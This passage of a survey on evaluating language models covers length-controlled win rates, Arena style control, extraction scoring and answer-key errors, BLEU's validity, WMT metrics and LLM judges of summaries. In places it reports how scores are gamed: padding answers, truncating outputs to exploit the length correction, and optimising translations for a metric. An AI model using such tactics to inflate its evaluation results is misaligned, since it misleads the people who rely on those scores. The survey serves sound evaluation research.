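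For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all the pairs directly, which requires no more comparisons than using an outside baseline. If a new method is meant to improve on a particular older one, the older method is the natural opponent. For a long leaderboard, they suggest choosing a mid-ranked baseline after a small trial and reporting the share of informative prompts. A mid-ranked baseline has to be replaced as models improve, and scores against the old and new baselines are not directly comparable. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, instead uses a fixed set of 20 opponents whose win rates are spread from about 2% to 96%.

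### Length control in AlpacaEval

LLM judges and people tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction is a logistic regression on the judge's recorded preferences:

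log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term measures how much better the tested model is than the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two outputs, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so the first extra paragraph changes this term more than the fifth does. The program estimates φ separately for each model.

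To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.5, and the outputs are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.18, which is a win rate of about 55%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the win rate falls to 45%, although the judge's verdicts haven't changed.

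The adjusted figure estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its outputs were as long as the baseline's. In the test with GPT-4 Turbo, the adjustment narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

The main objection is that an answer can be longer because it includes useful detail. A letter that tells the landlord when the boiler failed and the date by which the tenant expects a repair is longer and better than one that leaves these out. The regression doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding, or specify whether a shortened letter would lose the deadline or a repeated apology. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption. In their data, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still won only 41.9% of the time after the correction, either because the correction left some of the length bias in place or because the concise answers were worse.

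The length correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

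### Style control in Arena

In August 2024 Arena applied the same idea to human votes. Li and colleagues expanded the Bradley–Terry regression to include the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. They divided the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so a 20-word difference counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40 words. Length had by far the largest effect. When all four features were included, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

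AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena estimates a single effect for all models. The objection that length can reflect real quality applies to both. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps may be both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and say they hope to run randomised trials of the effects of length and formatting.

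The right correction may also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry for its ranking of search tools, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added similar terms for two biases in votes from a new kind of battle, which starts partway through a chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length, because being on the left can't make an answer better.

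It makes sense to publish raw and adjusted scores together, because a raw score shows which answers the judge preferred, while an adjusted score estimates which it would have preferred if the answers had been alike in length or style.

### What a win rate cannot show

Bradley–Terry strengths have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model on a leaderboard leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to the other scores. Two models 70 points apart could both give excellent legal advice or both invent statutes. Win rates are also relative, so a model's win rate against a fixed baseline can rise from 50% to 80% while the model still answers most of the questions wrong.

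LMArena, as the site was then called, told voters they could choose a tie or reject both responses, but the rating may lose this distinction. Elo code quoted in *Human level representation?*, an online discussion, gives each model half a win in both cases, so two bad answers have the same effect as two equally good ones. One participant proposed counting "both bad" as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI, which would lower both models' scores.

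A judge that rates each answer separately, as in MT-Bench, can give both answers a 2. But in Ayyagari's tests, average ratings differed by about two points depending on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room to separate good models.

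## Extraction: audits of the answer key and the matching rule

Extraction means copying stated facts from a document into fixed fields, such as the termination date of a contract. References are easiest to defend in extraction because anyone with the document can check a field's value. Researchers call the full set of reference values the answer key, and a matching rule determines whether an output counts as equal to the key's value. A score can still mislead if the key contains errors or the rule is too strict or too loose.

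### Missing, wrong and invented values

A system can leave out a value that the document contains, return a wrong one, or invent one for a field that the document leaves blank. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 PDFs such as credit agreements and company filings, records these errors separately because they carry different risks. Someone who sees that a termination date is missing may look it up, but an invented date may go straight into a database.

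The usual summary is again precision, recall and F1, this time counted over fields:

precision = correct values / values the system returned

recall = correct values / values in the key

Suppose the answer key for a contract has ten fields, eight with values and two blank. A system returns five correct values and one wrong value, misses two, and invents a value for one of the blank fields. It returned seven values, so precision is 5/7, recall is 5/8 and F1 is 0.67.

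Studies differ in how they count the wrong value and the blanks. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, a case study at the German central bank, treat a wrong value as a miss, so it lowers recall but not precision. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, who extracted details of animal studies from old reports at Bayer and Roche, treat it as a false positive, so it lowers precision but not recall. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, count every single-valued field and give credit for a blank correctly left blank. The same output gets different scores under each rule:

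| Counting rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong value lowers both; correct blanks don't count | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| A wrong value is only a miss | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| A wrong value is only a false positive | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Every field counts, including correct blanks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

How a rule treats blanks matters most on forms with many unused fields. If the contract had 20 more blank fields and the system left them all blank, the last rule would give 0.87 and the other rules' results would not change. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) excludes such fields because a value missing from both the answer key and the output is little evidence of correct extraction. On a crowded tax form, though, systems often fill in fields that should be empty, so leaving them blank is a success. Precision figures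 from two studies are comparable only if both used the same counting rule.

### Lists and linked values

When the answer is a list, the scoring program has to pair output items with items in the key before comparing them. Suppose a lease lists four different rent payments, and the system misses the first but copies the other three correctly. Pairing by position would compare the second payment with the first, the third with the second, and the fourth with the third, and mark all three wrong. If each copied payment is instead paired with the same payment in the key, precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86.

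Zhang and colleagues align records with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the fewest mismatched cells. Unmatched records lower recall if they are in the key and precision if they are in the output.

Even after alignment, scoring each cell separately can hide errors in how values are linked. Suppose the key has two research findings, that exercise correlates with blood pressure at −0.30 and that diet correlates with weight at 0.50. If the output swaps the two numbers, four of its six cells are right but both findings are false. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) therefore scores whole tuples, or sets of linked values. A tuple counts as correct only if every part matches and it comes from the right article. On 52 articles from five disciplines, models generally did worse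 as the number of linked values grew. Anyone who plans to use the extracted findings in a meta-analysis needs the tuple score.

### When two values count as the same

In one example from product data, the key is "Fiji" and the model returns "Fiji Natural Artesian Water". Exact match is too strict here and gives 0. Token F1 gives 0.4 because only one of the output's four words is in the key. A substring match gives 100% because it compares the shorter text with each stretch of the longer one and reports how closely the best stretch matches.

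The same substring rule accepts some serious errors:

| Key | Output | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | Fiji Natural Artesian Water | 0 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| leather | faux leather | 0 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 65 inches | 55 inches | 0 | 0.50 | 89% |

Programs often accept anything above 80%, so all four outputs would pass. The correct answer "65-Inch" scores 86%, lower than the wrong size in the last row.

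Hamotskyi and colleagues had this problem with bond issue amounts. In German notation, "10.000,00" (ten thousand) and "100.000,00" (a hundred thousand) are very similar strings. The researchers scored the same extractions with string matching and with an LLM judge. The judge gave lower scores than string matching only for the principal amount, the one mainly numeric field, which suggests that string matching was accepting wrong amounts. They had not yet tested the judge against human verdicts.

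With words, it can be unclear whether extra detail is an error. In one example, the key has "country music artist" and the model returned "American country music artist". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) counts this as an invention because the source text doesn't mention "American", but it counts a missing "ISBN:" in front of a book number as a harmless difference in format. A substring rule accepts both, because telling them apart requires the source text and some understanding of the field.

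One remedy is to choose a matching rule for each field. Ferguson and colleagues require exact equality for identifiers, allow amounts to differ by 0.1%, and use a language model to compare free text. Another remedy is to report scores at several levels of strictness. Tan and colleagues give a strict score, a medium score that also accepts correct answers with extra detail, and a lenient score that also accepts answers with less detail. The Fiji answer would fail at the strict level and pass at the medium one.

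### How much the matching rule can change a result

*Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) compared the effect of the matching rule with the effect of the model. The study used 200 products from MAVE, a large dataset of product descriptions, with 40 products in each of five categories. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each extracted the brand, colour, size and material of every product with four prompts, which made 6,400 predictions. The study scored them by exact match and by a substring rule that accepted matches of 80% or more.

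| Average F1 | Exact match | Substring match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.496 | 0.617 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.109 |

Under the substring rule, the two models' F1 scores differed by only 0.005. The choice of prompt changed F1 by at most 0.024. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the matching rule changed F1 about 23 times as much as the choice of model did.

That ratio depends as much on the two models as on the rule. Their scores differed by only 0.005, and any effect looks large beside a gap that small. Models can differ far more under a single matching rule. In *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of completed government forms, their scores ranged from 9.7% to 98.0%. The product study does show that scores from papers with different rules are not comparable, and that the rule can affect a close contest. By exact match, Gemini led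 by 0.017, about three times the 0.005 gap.

The matching rule can also change which prompt seems worth using. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini's F1 from 0.493 to 0.556 by exact match, but only from 0.618 to 0.639 by substring match. Much of the exact-match gain probably came from copying the answer key's format.

The study's other main figure calls for more caution. Of the 3,172 predictions that failed exact match, 737 (23.2%) passed the substring rule. Dwivedi and Soni report this share as the probability that an exact-match failure is really correct, and call it the key's noise rate. But they define "correct" as passing the substring rule, which would also accept "faux leather" for "leather". And a difference in format doesn't make the key wrong; "Fiji", for example, is a valid brand name.

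The gain in F1 does not independently support the 23.2%, because both figures count the same changed verdicts with different denominators. The 737 predictions are 11.5% of all 6,400, and the average gain in F1 was also 0.115. The paper also cites a kappa of 0.769 between the two rules as a sign that the looser one finds real matches. That kappa follows from the same counts and would be the same if all 737 predictions were wrong.

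The only separate evidence is that the researchers checked 50 of the 737 by hand and judged all 50 correct. If the 50 were a random sample, that result would mean that at least about 94% of the 737 were correct. The researchers call the cases "representative" but don't say how they picked them. The published examples include "Purple and silver" for "Purple" and "Mesh and synthetic" for "Mesh", which some readers would reject. In a better check, people would read the product descriptions and judge a random sample of answers without knowing which rule had accepted each one. The sample should also include some of the 2,435 predictions that failed both rules, since a string comparison would miss a correct "navy" for "dark blue".

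### Language models that compare values with a key

An LLM judge can decide whether an output means the same as the value in the answer key. Because it checks the output against a reference rather than against another output, its verdicts can go into the same formulas for precision and recall. Three studies from 2026 compared such judges' verdicts with people's.

Tan and colleagues drew 100 pairs of output and key tuples, balanced across the judge's four possible verdicts: exact, too much detail, too little detail, and no match. Two annotators who couldn't see the judge's verdicts agreed with each other on 93% of pairs (kappa 0.906). Where they agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 85% of the time (kappa 0.80), or about 14 errors in 93 pairs. This comparison leaves out the pairs people found hardest. Some of the errors would not change a score, because the medium level treats "exact" and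 "too much detail" alike. The annotators checked the judge but not the answer key. A single expert had written the key, and nobody else had annotated the articles independently.

In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) had three people each compare 518 tables extracted from PDFs with the originals and rate them from 0 to 10. The paper compares the average ratings with automatic scores using Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, reached 0.93 as a judge. The best rule-based score reached 0.70, and TEDS, the usual one, reached 0.68. Rule-based scores penalize harmless layout changes heavily but penalize a lost decimal point (1.12 becoming 112) or minus sign very little, because these errors change only one character.

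The rating screen in this study showed the human raters possible errors that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, which may have drawn them and the LLM judges to the same errors. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even the weakest of eight judges reached 0.76. The best judges also agreed with each other more closely than the human raters did, which Horn and Keuper attribute to a bias that the models share.

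The ranking of the 21 PDF tools tested depended on the score used. Mistral OCR 3 came first on TEDS, with 0.88 against 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the judge's ratings, with 9.55 out of 10, and Mistral OCR 3 came fourth, with 8.89.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests lists of facts, such as the songs by one artist that were nominated for an award. Most of its tests ask for facts from memory, but the matching problem is the same as in extraction. A program uses ROUGE-1 to pair each item in the output with an item in the key, and a judge then decides whether each pair matches. The pairing was right 99.7% of the time. In 571 answers containing 3,313 items graded by people, F1 from the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.965 with F1 from the human grades. Asking the judge to assess the whole list at once worked poorly, because it tended to accept a list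 if most of the items looked plausible.

These results support using a judge to match names, phrases and table layouts, but they don't show that a judge is reliable for every field. For amounts and dates, a simple numeric comparison is cheaper and safer.

### Errors in the key

Wrong values in the key penalise correct outputs, and they matter most when systems make few errors of their own. Barzelay and colleagues tried to avoid such errors in the key by having software write known values into blank US government forms. But a language model had to work out which field each value belonged to, and it could make mistakes such as confusing a city with a state. The researchers reviewed 428 documents that an automated audit had flagged and 60 random documents that it had passed. They found 6 errors among the roughly 660 fields in those 60 documents. They estimate that 98.5% of the final key is right.

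A perfect system would therefore score about 98.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.3%. Barzelay and colleagues warn that above 95%, a gap of one point or less may come from errors in the key. Confidence intervals based on resampling the documents don't cover this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same key. Items that every system gets wrong are a good place to look for errors in the key. On 91 forms, all 18 models that could read images lost marks, and in a sample of these forms, most of the top models' apparent errors came from the key.

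Checking only suspicious items finds errors quickly but can't give an error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a set of questions about long documents by rechecking those that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and it reports that the overall error rate remains unmeasured. This method also misses cases where the system and the answer key made the same mistake, so the corrections may favour systems similar to the one that prompted them. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instead checked 481 questions spread across all their categories and found errors in 8, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%).

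Shared mistakes are also a risk when models help to write the key. For real documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems, provisionally accepted any value on which they all agreed, and had reviewers settle the disagreements. This saves much labour, but if every system misreads an ambiguous date the same way, the error enters the key and a system that reads the date correctly loses a mark. LlamaIndex, the company behind the benchmark, also makes the product that ranked first, with 95.6% against 93.6% for a coding agent using GPT-5.5. A two-point lead is convincing only if the key's errors amount to less than that or affect both systems equally.

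An existing database may also be a poor answer key. At Bayer, experts spent about 86 hours extracting 44 fields from 205 study reports. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues compared the company's database with these new values on the 28 fields that both included, and the database's average F1 was 82.5%. Many start dates were wrong, probably because older systems had defined the start of a study differently. The language model's output, combined with some database values, had an average F1 of 98.8% on the same reports and 97.0% on 39 new ones. The team had also used the original 205 reports to refine its prompts. If Bayer had used the database as its answer key, it would have marked many correct extractions as errors.

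Errors in an answer key can also change which system comes first, as studies of other tasks have found. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), correcting errors in a benchmark for turning questions into database queries substantially changed the systems' ranking. In *RePOPE* (2025), which corrected yes-or-no answers about objects in images, some of the highest-ranked models fell to the bottom.

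### Pairwise preference for extraction

Researchers have rarely tested pairwise preference directly on extraction. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) reports one small test, in which models listed the factual claims worth checking in 60 Czech comments on news articles. Annotators saw the comment, the answer key and two models' lists, and voted for the better list or for both. Each group of four models received 120 judgements.

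GPT-4o mini came first on every key-based score but third in the votes, with 38 against 40 each for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 with added context, and 28 for plain GPT-4.1. The likely reason is that the other models returned more claims. On average, GPT-4o mini returned 0.43 more claims per comment than the key, while the others returned 1.23 to 1.65 more. The extra claims lowered the key-based scores but seem to have bothered the voters less. When the researchers told the models how many claims to return, GPT-4o mini fell to last place in both the votes and the key-based scores. With one of the two LLM judges, the key-based scores then ranked all four models in the same order as the votes.

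Gaps of two votes mean little, but the test does show that people can weigh an extra item differently than a key-based score does. A fact-checker can discard an extra claim in seconds, but in a database it may become a false record. The voters could see the key, so the test doesn't show how well preference works without one.

For most fields, preference scores lack information that an answer key provides. The law firm can't tell from a 60% win rate how many termination dates a system gets wrong or whether its errors are omissions or inventions, and it can't compare the win rate with a required accuracy, such as 99% of dates correct. At the German central bank, about 90% of the securities that the language models marked as eligible collateral were eligible. The bank can weigh that figure against the risk it is willing to take.

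Pairwise comparison is also inefficient when systems are accurate. On the government forms, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 82.8% of documents completely right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81.0%, so at least 63.8% of the documents were completely right for both models. A careful judge could only declare a tie on those documents.

Preferences are more useful for free-text fields. A field such as "the conditions under which the tenant may end the lease early" has many correct wordings, and one answer may be clearer or more complete than another. A reader comparing two outputs can also consider how serious the errors are, while F1 gives a wrong loan amount the same weight as a wrong postcode.

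Comparing two values also helps when the answer key may be wrong. A reviewer can check the key's value and the model's value against the source page, without knowing which value came from the key, and choose the one the document supports. The reviewer must also be able to accept both values if they are the same correct date in different formats, such as "31 March 2027" and "March 31, 2027", or reject both if they give the signing date when the field asks for a different date.

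## Translation and summarisation: correlations with human ratings

A translation or summary can be correct in too many ways to list in an answer key, so researchers test metrics against human ratings. They score a set of outputs with the metric, ask people to rate the same outputs, and calculate the correlation between the two, either for single outputs or for the averages of whole systems. A high correlation means that the metric could have replaced those raters for those texts, but the metric may not work for later systems, and the raters may have missed what matters.

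### BLEU's original test

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news translated into English by the three machine systems and two human translators mentioned earlier. One human translator was a native English speaker, and the other was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers rated translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, judging only readability and fluency. Ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated the same translations. None of the twenty raters was a professional translator. The five BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' average ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' average ratings.

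A high correlation is easy to get from five points with a wide gap between the human translators and the programs. BLEU gave the programs 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the human translators 0.19 and 0.26. If the raters had given all three programs the same low mark and both human translators the same high one, the correlation would still have been 0.95, although those ratings would not show which program was best. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.96 from five points runs from about 0.51 to nearly 1.

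The comparison of the two best programs is better evidence. Their BLEU scores differed by only 0.01, and both groups of raters also put them close together and in the same order. BLEU put the two human translators 0.06 apart, a bigger gap than between the best and worst programs, but the Chinese speakers' ratings showed no reliable difference between them. Papineni and colleagues suggest that these raters paid more attention to meaning than to fluency. If so, BLEU measured fluency more than accuracy in this case.

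### Reiter's review of 284 correlations

By 2017 there were enough such tests for a systematic review. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, and kept correlations based on at least five systems or five texts.

Reiter took the standard for a good correlation from medicine, where a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, the amount of virus in the blood is a surrogate for how long and how well a person with AIDS lives. The German institute that assesses medical treatments gives weight to a surrogate only if reliable studies show at least a medium correlation with the real outcome. In Reiter's version, a correlation of 0.85 or more is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium, and 0 to 0.70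 is low.

The correlations were mostly medium or high for ranking translation systems, but poor for single translations. For other kinds of generated text, they were poor for both systems and single outputs. One reason for the weak results on single translations is that BLEU is very sensitive to wording. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on sign language translation, compared differently worded versions of the same sentences. BLEU varied by 7.7 points (out of 100) between versions with the same meaning, while the gap between these versions and unrelated sentences was only 16.5 points.

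Even for ranking translation systems, the results varied a great deal. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a competition in which people rank the entries, and Reiter collected BLEU's correlations with those rankings for news translated between German and English:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
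| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Only six of the 20 figures reach 0.70. The German-to-English results from 2013 onwards gave good reason to trust BLEU, but in 2014 it was a poor guide for English-to-German. The statistic changed in 2014 from Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, to Pearson's, but that can't explain the jump in 2013 or the difference between the two directions in 2014. Some of the variation is probably chance, since each figure depends on one year's entries. Reiter concludes that BLEU's validity depends on the systems, texts and rating method, which makes it hard to predict whether BLEU will work in a new setting.

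The human ratings were also only an indirect measure of how useful the texts were in practice. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and all those correlations were low or negative. None studied people using a system in real life. Reiter supports using BLEU to check translation systems during development, but not to judge single texts, to evaluate other kinds of generated text or to provide the main evidence for a scientific claim. Even so, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) found that most studies of models that describe computer code still rely on overlap scores.

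### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

WMT also runs the main annual test of translation metrics. It used to report Pearson's correlation, which a single very good or very bad system can raise sharply. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes the measures that replaced it. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Soft pairwise accuracy also accounts for how certain each ordering is. Each pair's score is 1 minus the difference between two p-values for "A is better than B", one from the human ratings and one from the metric. If people can hardly tell A from B, a metric that strongly favours either one scores lower. A metric that gave every system the same score would get at least 0.5 on this measure.

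*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics and LLM judges on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then rated it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). The researchers measured agreement with human ratings on single segments, which were often whole paragraphs, using a form of pairwise accuracy that compares only translations of the same source and credits correctly predicted ties.

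Tencent's report on its translation models, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reprints WMT's official 2026 results for eight translation directions. The table shows both years. chrF measures overlap in character sequences, and spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word fragments. Four of the six metrics used a reference, the exceptions being the two LLM judges.

| | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
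|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |

In both years, the best LLM judges ranked systems better than the overlap scores did, though by 2026 chrF was only 0.034 behind. The two years' results for single segments look contradictory. In 2025 chrF beat every general-purpose LLM judge, and a control metric that used only the translation scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1. In 2026 the LLM judges were well ahead.

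Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the 2025 result. They had chosen difficult source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages than before. Tied scores probably contributed too. Another control metric used only the source, so it gave every translation of a segment the same score. Its accuracy was 0.193 because people gave equal scores to about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered translations at random and never declared a tie would be right on half of the remaining 81%, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4's accuracy was only 0.352, although it was among the best at ranking systems. The most likely explanation is that it gave the same score to many translations that people scored differently.

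The 2026 segment measure correlates the sizes of score differences, which may penalise ties less. The language pairs and judges also changed, so we can't measure how much LLM judges improved by comparing the two years' results.

Another cause of COMET's low system-level score in 2025 was that some translation systems had optimised their outputs for metrics of this kind. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely moved from 0.770. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), WMT's organisers had warned that their preliminary ranking, which used automatic metrics, might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. They called human evaluation more reliable and based the official ranking on it. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi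 (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system that year, with no preliminary selection by automatic metrics.

### Summaries and the four qualities people rate

Overlap scores failed conspicuously in summarisation when developers began prompting general language models instead of training a model for the task. In 2022 Goyal, Li and Durrett reported that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of older, fine-tuned models, although GPT-3's ROUGE scores were much lower.

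GPT-3's ROUGE scores may have been low because it expressed the same content in different words, which ROUGE penalises. Or the reference summaries may have been poor, in which case a model trained to imitate them would score high for reproducing their faults. Both explanations may be true, and the low scores alone don't show which problem was worse.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings on seven datasets. These covered more kinds of document: news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. The table gives Kendall's tau for three of the datasets. SummaC uses a language model to check whether the source text supports the summary, so it needs no reference. The last column is for a majority vote of three fairly small LLM judges.

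| What people rated | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SummaC | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: accuracy | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| News: coverage | −0.21 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| News: coherence | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| News: fluency | −0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Scientific papers: accuracy | −0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scientific papers: coverage | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
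| Government reports: accuracy | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Government reports: coverage | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.46 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

On news, ROUGE-L had a moderate correlation with accuracy and almost none with coherence. This makes sense because two summaries can share most of their words with a reference even if only one is well organised. The LLM judges did better on all four qualities. Their advantage mostly disappeared on the much longer scientific papers and government reports, and they rated coverage of the government reports no better than chance. Newer and larger models may do better on long documents, but a good result on news is weak evidence that a judge can assess a summary of a long report.

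Nguyen and colleagues describe their approach as reference-free, so some of the ROUGE scores may measure overlap with the source document instead of a reference summary. That would reward copying. On patents, three of the six models copied long passages and got high ROUGE scores, but annotators gave them low marks for clarity.

The number of systems is also small. The dataset of scientific papers has about 200 summaries by 12 models. ROUGE-L's tau of 0.39 would be highly significant across 200 single summaries, but the paper reports it as not significant, so the correlation must be across the averages of the 12 models. The same reasoning applies to the patents, where one LLM judge reached a tau of 1.0 for coverage by putting a handful of models in the right order. The full results for automatic metrics also include 320 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual significance test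 by chance.

The results for the Reddit posts come from thousands of single summaries, and the gap between the two kinds of score was small. ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.24 for accuracy, 0.28 for coverage and 0.09 for coherence, compared with 0.29, 0.33 and 0.16 for the LLM judges' majority vote. On this dataset, neither would be a safe way to decide whether a particular summary is good.

### LLM judges that prefer machine-written summaries

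An LLM judge can also favour one kind of writer over another. For *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), Fang, Liu and colleagues collected over 94,000 judgements in which an LLM chose between a human summary and a machine-written one. The articles came from a news dataset and a collection of how-to guides. To reduce the effect of length, the researchers kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the summarising models to write about 100. Most of the nine judges had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same.

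The judges rarely chose the human summary. They chose the machine-written one more often when it shared fewer words with the human one, as measured by the average of two BLEU and two ROUGE scores. Eight of the nine judges showed this pattern, which also held for summaries written by a model with only 1 billion parameters. When the two summaries were very similar, most judges tended to choose by position, favouring either the first or the last. This is unsurprising, since there is little to choose between two nearly identical summaries.

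ROUGE and these judges would therefore often rank the same summaries in opposite orders, because a machine summary that shares few words with the human one gets a low ROUGE score but is the kind the judges most often preferred. Fang and colleagues interpret this preference as a bias towards machine-written text, perhaps because language models share a recognisable style. But they had no human ratings of the summaries, so the judges may be biased, the human summaries may be poor references, or both. If the human summaries were often poor, a careful reader might also have chosen the machine's, as people did with GPT-3.

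To separate these explanations, readers would have to compare the same pairs without knowing who wrote them. If they preferred the human summaries where the LLM judges preferred the machine's, that would be good evidence of bias. Until someone does this, a high win rate against human writers from an LLM judge is not enough to conclude that a model writes better summaries.

### Fluent summaries that are not faithful

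A summary is unfaithful if it contains a claim its source doesn't support. Raters can detect this only by checking the source. The English-speaking raters in the BLEU study judged only readability, so they could have given a fluent sentence with an invented fact the top score. Checking is also hard, and the raters in Gehrmann's data often disagreed.

LLM judges can find many unfaithful summaries if the prompt asks about accuracy. Two of Nguyen and colleagues' datasets contain news summaries that people had checked for accuracy sentence by sentence. For individual summaries, the majority vote of the LLM judges had a tau of 0.62 with the human ratings in the first dataset and 0.65 in the second. ROUGE-L had a tau of −0.02 in the first, where it was no help in telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, and 0.30 in the second.

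Other tests are less encouraging. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, took human-written summaries of scientific articles and added up to five sentences from unrelated documents, one at a time. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate each version. Its average ratings for informativeness and fluency tended to rise as the researchers added irrelevant sentences, while those for consistency with the source were barely correlated with the number of additions. Only its ratings for coherence clearly tended to fall. A smaller judge, Prometheus 7B, lowered its ratings for relevance and fluency but, like Llama, raised those for informativeness. These results show the direction of the changes but not their size, which may have been slight.

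ROUGE fell every time in this test, almost inevitably, because the original summary was itself the reference. It began with a perfect score, which any added sentence could only lower. The result doesn't show that ROUGE would detect an invented sentence in an ordinary summary, where most of the wording already differs from the reference.

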